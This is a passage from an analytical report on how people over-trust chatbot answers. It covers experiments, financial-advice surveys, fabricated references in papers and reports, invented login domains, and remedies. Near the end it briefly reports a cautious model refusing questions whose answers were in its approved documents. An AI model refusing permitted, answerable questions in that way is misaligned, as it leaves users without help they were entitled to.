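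Three experiments with 1,372 people used puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. A chatbot based on GPT-4o was set at random to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each puzzle. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% of the puzzles when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give the wrong one. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

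People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. People working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. A better measure of the harm is the fall in accuracy of about 14 points, from 46% to 32%. Participants opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles with faulty advice. If the advice affected only those who opened the chat, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when consulted, turning a right answer into a wrong one roughly one time in four.

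The name also goes beyond what the experiment measured, because Shaw and Nave recorded participants' answers but not their reasoning. Some participants may have read the chatbot's short explanation, thought about it and been persuaded, which is a different failing from not thinking. They also did not measure whether people withheld an answer, so only Marcoccia's results bear directly on suspended judgment.

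### The case for not checking

Shaw and Nave add that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their data support this. In Study 1, people with a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for those without it.

The argument for relying on a tool is stronger when the tool is usually right, because every check takes time. Suppose it is wrong with probability p, a check would catch a share d of its errors, and acting on an error would cost L. A check that costs c is then worth making when

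p × d × L > c

Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 90% of errors, and a user values her time at £15 an hour. She first asks which budgeting app is free. A wrong answer would cost her a £5 subscription, and checking takes four minutes. Later she asks about taking money out of her pension, where a mistake could lead to a £17,500 tax charge, the same amount a user would have risked by following an answer in Saturn's test. Looking up the rule herself takes two hours, and full professional advice costs £2,000.

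| Decision and check | Loss if wrong | Cost of check | Average loss avoided | Check pays if error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting app, quick look | £5 | £1 | £0.23 | 22% |
| Pension, looking up the rule | £17,500 | £30 | £788 | 0.2% |
| Pension, professional advice | £17,500 | £2,000 | £788 | 13% |

She should accept the answer about the app but look up the pension rule, even if the tool were wrong only one time in 500. Paying an adviser solely to check the pension answer would be worth it at a 25% error rate, the upper end of the range that Saturn's results imply for answers containing a false statement, but not at 5%. Although an adviser does much more than check one rule, the price helps explain why people who would like a second opinion go without.

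### Where the argument fails

The formula is sound, but users often don't have the numbers it needs. Most people learn how accurate a chatbot is from everyday questions. If it gives the wrong closing time for a shop, they find out that evening, but they may not discover a mistake about pension tax for years, if ever. The tool may therefore seem equally reliable on both kinds of question, even though it is likely to do worse on rules that appear in few places.

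Users who don't look up the pension rule are probably misjudging mainly the loss from a wrong answer, because checking is worthwhile at almost any plausible error rate. Someone who has never heard of the tax charge has no reason to include £17,500 in her calculation, and a chatbot that omits the charge won't prompt her to. She may therefore see little reason to check, even though she is among the users who would gain most from it.

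The quality of the check matters too. If she asks the same model again and it repeats the error, d is close to zero and the check is worthless, however quick it is. The effort of checking also doesn't explain Marcoccia's results, because "I don't know" takes almost no time to type. People in those experiments seem to have answered because they thought they now knew.

### Money: the price of advice and the missing safety net

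Sheldon Mills led a review of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 5,026 adults, commissioned in April 2026. In the survey, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. Using the tools may build trust, or people who already trust them may be more likely to start using them.

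AI use was highest for the harder decisions. Among people who reviewed investments, 20% used AI to help, compared with 17% of those managing debt, 16% of those planning their tax and 7% of those dealing with bills and subscriptions. By the formula above, checking is most valuable for these harder decisions. A professional would also help most with them, but only 9% of consumers take traditional financial advice.

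Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, based on its September 2025 survey, reports that the most common reason for choosing each AI tool was that it was free. Only 28% of ChatGPT users mentioned the quality of its results. About 17% of people who search with AI said they often or always use it in place of a finance professional, as did 28% of those aged 18 to 34. People relied more on AI than on traditional search for only two purposes, managing money and drafting text.

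Many users wrongly believe that somebody will compensate them for errors. In Mills's survey, only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress if financial advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* describes a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. Of these, 44% thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation from one of two official schemes. An investor who expects a refund will assume that an error would cost almost nothing and see little point in checking.

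Knowing that chatbots make mistakes doesn't always stop people from relying on them. In the same survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on its output. The two figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents held both views.

Reported trust in these tools also depends on what a survey asks. Among AI users in Mills's survey, 75% trusted AI to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. In the Which? survey, at least 70% of the users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot trusted the particular tool a fair amount or a lot, compared with the 47% who trusted AI search results in general. A headline such as "a quarter of adults trust AI with their money" therefore depends heavily on the wording of the survey question. Mills's survey also identifies an "over reliant" group of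 7%, who lack confidence in using AI but are less aware of its limits. That label describes their attitudes, and the survey did not observe whether they acted on wrong answers.

### Human advisers and chatbots

People generally rely on chatbots for reasons other than thinking them better than professionals. *AI Advisors and the Competence-Judgment Tradeoff in Information Disclosure*, a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Chicago, found that participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent. Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that people were willing to tell a financial adviser about a medical emergency but less willing to admit to frivolous spending, and that such embarrassment made them more willing to confide in an AI. Someone ashamed of her credit card debt may prefer a chatbot even when human help is free, and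 she is also less likely to show its answer to anyone who could correct it.

People who prefer advice from professionals can still be swayed by text that only sounds professional. *Trustworthy FinAInce* reports an experiment in which 285 American adults judged advice on eight financial decisions. The recommendation stayed the same, but the researchers varied the writing style (AI, expert or online community) and the label showing its source. People preferred the expert style even when there was no label. A chatbot can write in that style on request, so it can gain some of the trust that people place in advisers.

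There is little good evidence on how much money people lose as a result. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 19% of 2,000 American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, which ran the survey, sells access to human professionals. Respondents decided for themselves what had caused the loss, and an investment can fall in value even after sound advice. The figure also excludes people who overpaid tax without noticing, and any gains from good advice. The survey therefore doesn't establish how often chatbots were at fault, or whether the same people would have done better with a friend's tip.

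### Coursework: deadlines, beginners and second chatbots

Students usually have less reason than savers to wait when they are unsure of an answer. A saver can leave her pension alone for another month, but a student who leaves a question blank earns no marks for it. Most benchmarks score language models in much the same way, so students and models both do better by giving a doubtful answer than by giving none.

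Deadlines make it harder to spare time for checking, as on the night before an essay is due. It is less clear that time pressure makes people more likely to believe a wrong answer. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered scores, but these people opened the chatbot slightly less often than the others (50% of the time against 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). A real deadline may still do harm by leaving people no time to consult other sources, but the experiment could not show this because its puzzles left nothing to look up.

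A beginner may have to learn the subject before they can check an answer. Learners in the statistics experiment had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, even with a textbook and a search engine. Many learners also work alone, with nobody else to notice a mistake. Of the 776 people surveyed in February 2025 for *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025), 88% used language models to learn, and 89% of those learners mainly did so alone. The paper also cites a survey of 395 students in which only 20% of those aged 13 to 16 revised the AI's output, compared with up to half of older students.

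Learners who worry about false information do not always turn to a better source. Terzimehić and colleagues found that checking facts was the most commonly reported use of language models. Of the learners, 301, or about 44%, said they used the tools this way and also expressed concern about misinformation. The researchers think people may be trading accuracy for speed and convenience.

Some users check one AI tool against another. In the Which? survey, 23% of people who search with AI did this often or always, as did 36% of frequent users. Comparing answers can reveal errors. In the answers about the Italian comedy, the character was most associated with a scooter (ChatGPT), had no car of her own (Gemini), had a Toyota Auris (Claude) or had a Fiat 500 (Step 3.5 Flash). All four answers were wrong, but anyone who compared them would have noticed a problem.

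Agreement between tools is harder to interpret. Suppose two tools are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong only about 1% of the time. If the tools share half of their errors, perhaps because they were trained on the same web pages, they are both right on 85% of questions and both wrong on 5%, so an answer they agree on is wrong nearly 6% of the time. That is still better than relying on one tool, but the improvement is much smaller than a student is likely to assume.

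### Do people learn from the errors they meet?

Many users say they adjust how much they check to the stakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. Only 11% said they never verify its answers, while 38% said they always do and 51% said they do so selectively. A quarter of participants said they decide based on how serious a mistake would be. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

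About 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations, 20% reported a minor loss, and 49% reported no change. Unchanged trust does not necessarily mean complacency, because some people had been sceptical from the start.

These are self-reports, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Ryser and colleagues found that some participants who claimed to verify everything also accepted ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. A few participants lost trust only after seeing an example of a hallucination in the survey. They were recruited partly through the researchers' own university, whose students and staff may check more than most people. By contrast, participants in the citation experiment looked at the sources of fewer than one answer in ten. A global study cited by Ryser and colleagues found that 66% of employees relied on AI output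 without verifying it.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers better evidence that people can adjust, because it recorded what they did. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and accepted its right advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't separate their effects. But Marcoccia's payments came without feedback and changed behaviour only modestly, so feedback may well explain much of the improvement.

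People probably adjust their trust in a tool best when its errors show up quickly. A student whose chatbot-written code won't run learns within a minute that the chatbot can be wrong. A saver who misses a tax allowance because of a wrong answer may never be told, and so may go on thinking that the tool served her well.

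## How a wrong answer spreads

A saver whose chatbot gave her a wrong contribution limit may repeat it to her brother, quote it in a complaint to her bank or post it on a forum that other chatbots later search. Most errors that spread this way leave no record. Fabricated citations are the main exception because anyone can check whether the cited work exists. In May 2026, two research teams published audits that each covered about 100 million references. The evidence on financial errors comes mostly from companies with products to sell and from an ombudsman who reads consumers' complaints.

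### The same error for many users

A chatbot with millions of users can give the same wrong tax rule to everyone who asks, while a human adviser's mistake reaches only her own clients. Chatbots often vary their answers, but some errors are very stable. In Deutsch and Oca's tests, GPT-5.1 repeated two errors in mechanics every time.

A shared error misleads as many people on average as separate errors do. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question that a tool gets wrong 5% of the time. If each person's answer is independent of the others, about 50 people will receive a wrong one. If the tool gives everyone the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 receive a wrong one and a 95% chance that nobody does, which also averages 50. But when everyone has the same wrong answer, friends who compare answers will see no discrepancy. However, the developer can correct the error for everyone at once.

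Switching to another company's model gives limited protection against wrong answers, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. In a second dataset with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

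Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is mistaken, the best models will agree on the right answer and the test will count it as wrong. That could explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, made very similar forecasting errors. Each model estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. However, this measure can exaggerate how far models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated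 errors, although neither had shown any particular belief.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by contrast, ten models rarely invented the same reference. Naser (2026) asked them for academic references and collected 69,557, of which the fabricated share ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. But when three or more models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. This is consistent with the example in the first section, where three chatbots expanded PGGB in three different ways.

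Whether two models give the same wrong answer probably depends on the type of error. They are unlikely to invent the same title for a paper, because countless titles are plausible, but if they rely on an old tax threshold, they will find the same figure on the same web pages. Asking a second chatbot is therefore probably more useful for checking a reference than an ISA limit.

Saturn's results show that models often fail the same hard financial questions, but not whether they make the same mistakes. Randall gives an average pass rate of 12% on those questions, so two models picked at random will both fail at least 76% of them on average (100 − 12 − 12), whether or not their errors are correlated. But one model might leave out a deadline while the other invents a rule, and a user who compared the two answers could then notice a discrepancy. Saturn could settle the question by publishing how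 often the models gave the same wrong figure.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had influenced human forecasts. On Metaculus, a website where people predict events, 179 questions were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users' predictions moved towards the models' answers, but the shift was no longer statistically significant once Spiro accounted for both tending towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters who were considerably more accurate than the models, so people asking about their first pension are likely to be easier to influence.

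### From one user to other people

Professionals pass on AI errors too. In *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), Macabacus announced the results of a survey of its own users. The company sells software that helps finance firms create and check documents, and its announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. The 62% figure also doesn't show how often errors occur, because even a low error rate per document could produce it. If each document has a one in 200 chance of containing an AI error, someone who sends clients 200 documents has about a 63% chance of sending at least one with an error.

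Dext, which sells bookkeeping software, surveyed 500 British accountants and bookkeepers. Half of the firms had seen clients lose money by relying on tax and financial advice from tools like ChatGPT, according to Accountancy Age's *AI 'slop' in the books* (2026). The share of clients affected could be small. If every firm had 100 clients, a loss rate of about 0.7% among clients would be enough to expect this result. The accountants also compete with chatbots for this work, and they judged the cause of the losses themselves. Still, they are well placed to notice a mistake in a tax return, and some of the losses they describe must be real.

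The best evidence of false claims reaching an institution comes from the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. In its reply to the Mills Review, the Service describes AI-written submissions that cite laws, regulations and earlier ombudsman decisions that do not exist, or that analyse real ones wrongly. From a small early sample, it estimates that AI contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. The estimate covers all AI use, whether or not the responses contained errors, and the Service thinks AI helped some of these consumers present a coherent case.

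An AI tool can invent a decision in seconds, but a caseworker must search the records before ruling it out. Professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of any compensation, have answered provisional decisions of six to eight pages with replies of about 200 pages that contained multiple inaccuracies. The Service also reports that some people who rely heavily on AI take more entrenched positions and are more likely to ask for a final decision. Financial firms have told it that similar complaints slow their responses but do not yet cause serious operational problems.

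When caseworkers find a false claim, it should go no further in that case, but other consumers then wait longer for a decision. No one knows how many false claims caseworkers miss.

### Login addresses that nobody owns

A web address invented by a chatbot can become more dangerous over time. Suppose a customer asks where to log in to her bank, and the chatbot gives a plausible address that nobody has registered. She only gets an error page. But a fraudster who discovers the address can register it cheaply and put up a copy of the bank's login page, where the next customer given that address may enter her password.

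Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, published in July 2025, tested a model from the GPT-4.1 family by asking it where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The model named 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. The model did worse on smaller banks and credit unions than on global brands, as the theory of rare facts in the first section would predict.

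Netcraft's count doesn't show that the model gave a wrong address a third of the time, as Netcraft says, because it included each domain only once, however often the model gave it. If the model had given a correct address in 967 of 1,000 replies and a different wrong one in each of the other 33, the count could still have been 64 right domains and 33 wrong ones, though only 3.3% of the answers would have been wrong. The true error rate could be well below 34%, or above it if the model repeated wrong addresses more often than right ones.

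There is now some evidence that web addresses invented by AI models can lead to fraud. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) quotes Robert Duncan, a Netcraft vice president, warning that criminals could set up fake sites at these unused addresses. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since found criminals registering addresses 18 to 51 days after models invented them in its tests. This doesn't prove that the criminals got the names from a chatbot, because an address that a language model produces may also occur to a fraudster looking for a convincing imitation. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and neither reports how many people have lost money this way.

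A chatbot can also direct people to a fake page without inventing anything. When Netcraft asked Perplexity for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, the top link was a fraudulent copy on Google's free website service. Perplexity had found the copy by searching the web.

### Into official reports

False references have reached government reports. In August 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and higher education. CBC News found at least 15 references in it to works that do not exist. One was to a supposed 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. The same reference appears in a University of Victoria citation guide as a made-up example of formatting, which a person or program had mistaken for a reference to a real film. The pattern suggests that a chatbot was involved, but nobody has established how the references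 got into the report.

Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 to review its system for enforcing welfare rules. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025, disclosed in it that the team had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

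People who teach others how to cite can also publish faulty references. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial co-written by editors of a higher education journal were to non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors.

An outsider happened to check these documents, so they don't show how common such errors are in official reports. Policy documents also have no peer reviewers to catch the errors. Academic papers offer better evidence of their frequency, because researchers can test millions of references in the same way.

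### Two counts of fabricated references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (preprints are papers posted before journal review) and from PubMed Central, a large collection of published biomedical articles. The team looked up each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to set aside references to non-academic sources and repair titles that their software had extracted badly. They searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that remained unmatched.

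Some references fail such a search for ordinary reasons. The author may have misspelt the title, or the work may be an obscure book. Zhao and colleagues therefore didn't label individual references as fake. They took the share of unmatched references before chatbots became common as the normal level of error, and counted only the excess above it. These are their estimates for August 2025:

| Archive | Main subjects | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
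|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |

SSRN, where many economists and finance researchers post their working papers, has by far the highest rate of fabricated references. PubMed Central has a low rate but accounts for nearly two thirds of the total because of its size. The team estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, assuming that the trends would continue to the end of the year.

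The second audit found far fewer fabricated references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues published it as a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, they checked 97.1 million references in papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and identified 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers.

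Topaz's team looked for individual fabricated references in PubMed Central, where many references carry an identifier, a number that PubMed gives to each article it lists. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference in the citing paper. If the two didn't match, and the reference passed several filters against false alarms, the team searched for its title in four databases. They classed the reference as fabricated only if they found the title in none of the databases. The method had a precision of 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged were probably not fabricated.

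Both teams found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024. In Topaz's audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 by early 2026.

### Why the counts are so far apart

The gap between 146,932 and 4,046 exaggerates the disagreement, because the larger number covers four archives and the smaller one covers only part of PubMed Central. Topaz's study period also includes 2023 and early 2024, when fabricated references were still rare.

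It is fairer to compare the number of fakes per paper in PubMed Central in the second half of 2025. The papers in Zhao's sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in August. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives Topaz's rate for the last three months of the year as 51.3 per 10,000 papers. Zhao's rate is still about 27 times as high.

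Most of what remains probably comes from the identifiers. Topaz's team started with 125.6 million references but checked only those with a PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it can carry one only by mistake, for instance because a chatbot made up the number or a publisher's software attached the number of a similar article. Most of the fakes are therefore probably among the 28.5 million references without an identifier.

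The arithmetic fits this explanation. Topaz's team left out about 11.5 references per paper, and roughly 1.2% of those would have to be fabricated to close the gap with Zhao's estimate. That rate is high for a medical journal but lower than Zhao's rate for SSRN. Checking a few thousand of the omitted references by hand would show whether the explanation is right.

The two methods also err in different directions. Topaz's team estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fakes they missed, so their 4,046 is best read as a minimum. Zhao's estimate could be too high if untraceable references became more common for reasons other than AI. Databases take time to add new works, for example, so genuine references in recent papers may be harder to match than those in older ones. The Google Scholar search should have removed many of these from the count. Research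 fields with more signs of AI writing also had more untraceable references, which would be unlikely if slow databases were the main cause.

A third estimate also suggests that 4,046 is too low. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checks. They screened about 4,000 publications from 2025 with the company's software and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 contained a reference to a work that did not seem to exist. This is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times Topaz's rate for the same year, and the other 3,900 were not checked by hand. If the same rate held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. This is an estimate of publications, so it can't be compared directly with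 Zhao's 146,932 references.

Computer science conferences seem to have a worse problem. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. Their figure includes references to real works with a substantially wrong list of authors, so it is higher than a count of only nonexistent works would be.

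These counts don't measure how much harm the references do. In Topaz's audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references, and one in an introduction may not affect the findings. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini calls the analysis "simplistic" because it does not separate references that support a conclusion from those that don't. He considers AI-produced citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, but not wholly invented, a bigger problem. A database search for the title would not catch a real work cited for a claim it does not make. Zhao and colleagues think such citations are more common than invented works and harder to detect.

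### What reviewers and journals catch

Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references. In 85.3% of cases, the reference was still there after peer review and editing.

Some of the unmatched references counted in this figure were ordinary mistakes or obscure but real sources, and a journal would have had no reason to delete the real ones. The sample also includes only preprints that journals later published, so it leaves out those they rejected.

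Journals may stop more fake references by rejecting papers than by correcting reference lists. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in publications. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. But a rejected author can submit the paper to another journal without fixing the references.

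Preprint archives do less checking. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found fabricated references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But the moderators were not looking specifically for fabricated references, and an estimated 78.8% of these references still got through. Automatic reference checks could stop many of them, but cannot undo the spread of a paper that people have already read.

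Corrections after publication are rare. When Topaz's team did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Some of those papers were only weeks old, so the share may fall. One correction was made because the supposed author complained. Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an automatic notice that a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognise the work. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*. He reported it in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. This kind of complaint is impossible when the named author does not exist, and Zhao and colleagues found that the authors named in fabricated references were 22% less likely than others to match a real researcher's profile.

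### A reference older than ChatGPT?

A fabricated reference can get its own entry in Google Scholar, which scans the reference lists of the papers it covers and tries to match each item to a document. When it can't find the document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labeled "CITATION" and usually without a link to a text. This is useful for old books that exist only on paper, but it also means that a work nobody has written can appear in search results with a growing number of citations. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries had increased steeply since 2024.

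*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) traced a reference to a paper on education governance that does not exist, although its named authors are real and have published on similar subjects. Google Scholar showed 43 citations to it. When Tay, a librarian, asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and linked to another journal's page for one of the works that cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as false, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

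Some of the works that cite the made-up paper are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot may not have invented it. Someone could easily have merged two real titles into one, and others could have repeated the mistake. People have long copied references from other papers without reading the originals. Tay cites a well-known estimate from 2003 that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite.

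The dates don't establish whether the reference began with a person or a machine, because the dated works are of very poor quality and Tay doubts whether their dates are right. An archived copy from before November 2022 would be much better evidence of a human origin.

Whoever started it, the case shows that a single false reference is weak evidence that its author used AI. So does the film in the Education Accord, which a person had invented for a style guide. The rise in unmatched references across millions of papers is stronger evidence, because authors also misspelt and merged titles before 2022, yet the share of unmatched references in Zhao's four archives was fairly stable until then. Human carelessness can explain why fakes get copied, but it could explain the number of new ones only if it had suddenly increased.

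Zhao's audit may miss the fabricated references that have spread furthest, because the team accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. The ghost reference, with its 43 citations, might well pass that test.

### Back into chatbots

Retrieval is the quickest way for a false claim to get back into a chatbot's answers, because the tool only has to find a page that repeats the claim. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model. ChatGPT's answer to Tay is a direct example, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

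The same thing could happen with money if a saver posted a chatbot's wrong ISA limit on a forum and another tool later used the post as a source. Each step is realistic, since Which? found AI tools relying on Reddit threads for both travel and council tax, though it did not trace those threads back to an earlier chatbot. A wrong limit on a forum is easier to correct than a fake reference, because the tax authority publishes the correct limit, while there is no official page confirming that a paper does not exist.

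A later model may also learn the false claim in training. Zhao and colleagues expect this because developers train models on open archives like those where the team found the fakes, but they did not test it. Tay thinks false references in the training text are unlikely to make models repeat them, because each is such a tiny part of that text. By the logic of the first section, a model should indeed be unlikely to learn a title that appears in one paper, but it is more likely to learn one that appears in 43. An experiment could compare how often models produce known ghost references from before 2022 with how often they produce invented titles that nobody has published.

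Models may pick up broader human errors from what people write, but the evidence is indirect and weak. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus users tended to misjudge the same subjects as the language models did, with a correlation of 0.87. However, this correlation is across only five subject areas and fell just short of statistical significance. For questions settled after the launch, it was slightly negative.

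### Whether copies outnumber corrections

A simple model, which is only illustrative, helps to show when a false claim keeps spreading. Suppose that people or tools repeat each uncaught claim r times on average, and that someone catches a share d of the copies before anyone repeats them. Each uncaught claim then leads to

r × (1 − d)

new uncaught copies. If this number is above 1, each round of copying is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the claim dies out.

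If 1,000 false claims are each copied an average of 1.2 times (r = 1.2), they produce 1,200 copies. Checks that catch 15% of the copies leave 1,020, or 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 per original claim. Checks that catch half leave 600, or 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per original claim.

| | 15% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New copies in round 1 | 1,020 | 600 |
| New copies in round 5 | 1,104 | 78 |
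| New copies in round 10 | 1,219 | 6 |
| Total after round 10, including originals | 12,169 | 2,491 |

The turning point for r = 1.2 is a catch rate of 16.7%, so a small improvement on 15% would be enough to make the claims die out eventually, though very slowly. At 15%, the number of new copies is multiplied by 1.02 each round and would take 35 rounds to double. If a round takes a year, as it easily might in academic publishing, neither the decline nor the growth would be noticeable for a long time.

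The 15% is close to the share of unmatched references that disappeared between preprint and journal in Zhao's study. But that study followed the same reference through two versions of one paper, whereas d concerns copies that other people make. The value of r is a guess. Columbia Nursing reports that other papers and some systematic reviews already cite works from Topaz's list of fakes, but gives no average. An article with 43 citations is probably exceptional, and most fabricated references may never appear in a second paper.

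If r is well below 1, catching copies makes little difference. With r = 0.3, 1,000 false claims grow to about 1,340 when checks catch 15% of the copies and about 1,180 when they catch half. Most of the false claims in circulation would then be originals, so it would be most effective to stop them in the original answer. A wrong tax tip in a private chat probably has a low r. A false claim in a government report or a popular savings guide could have a much higher r, so a check before publication would prevent more copies there than in a private chat.

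## Ways to reduce wrong answers and misplaced trust

Publishers rarely correct a false reference once it is in print, and nobody is likely to correct a wrong tax limit given in a private chat. Most proposed remedies therefore act before the user relies on the answer. Some change the tool so that it makes fewer errors, and others change what people do with its answers. A fair comparison counts both the errors a remedy prevents and the right answers it withholds or leads people to reject. Otherwise, the best remedies would be to make the tool refuse every question or to teach users to believe none of its answers.

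### Letting the tool say "I don't know"

An abstention rule makes a tool answer "I don't know" when the model's confidence in its best answer is below a threshold. Suppose a tool with well-calibrated confidence receives 200 questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to 120 of them, 70% confident on 50 and 30% confident on the other 30.

| Minimum confidence to answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Right answers withheld |
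|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 42 | 0 |
| 50% | 170 | 21 | 9 |
| 90% | 120 | 6 | 44 |

The 50% threshold removes 21 wrong answers and 9 right ones. Raising it to 90% removes another 15 wrong answers but also another 35 right ones, which might be worthwhile for questions about pension tax but not for homework.

In the GPT-5 test described in the first section, abstaining whenever two answers disagreed removed about 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions, but it raised the number of unanswered questions from about seven to about 44 per 100. Everyday questions are mostly easier, so refusals would be less common, but many users would still find them annoying.

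A refusal can help a user who would otherwise copy a guess. People in Marcoccia's experiments almost stopped saying "I don't know" once an AI answer was available. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, call that phrase essential to students' learning. But someone with a form to finish may try another chatbot that will guess, which gives companies a reason to keep the confidence threshold for answering low.

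### Approved sources and a check on each claim

Retrieval should be safer when the tool searches only approved, dated documents. A pension provider could restrict its assistant to the current scheme booklet and the tax authority's website, and label each page with the period it covers. It would then be much less likely to quote a tax rate that ended in 2024 or take advice from a Reddit thread. But the assistant could not answer questions outside those documents, and staff would have to replace pages whenever the rules changed. A cautious model may also refuse questions whose answers are in the documents. Most of GPT-4o's errors in the Korean test of financial conversations were refusals of this kind.

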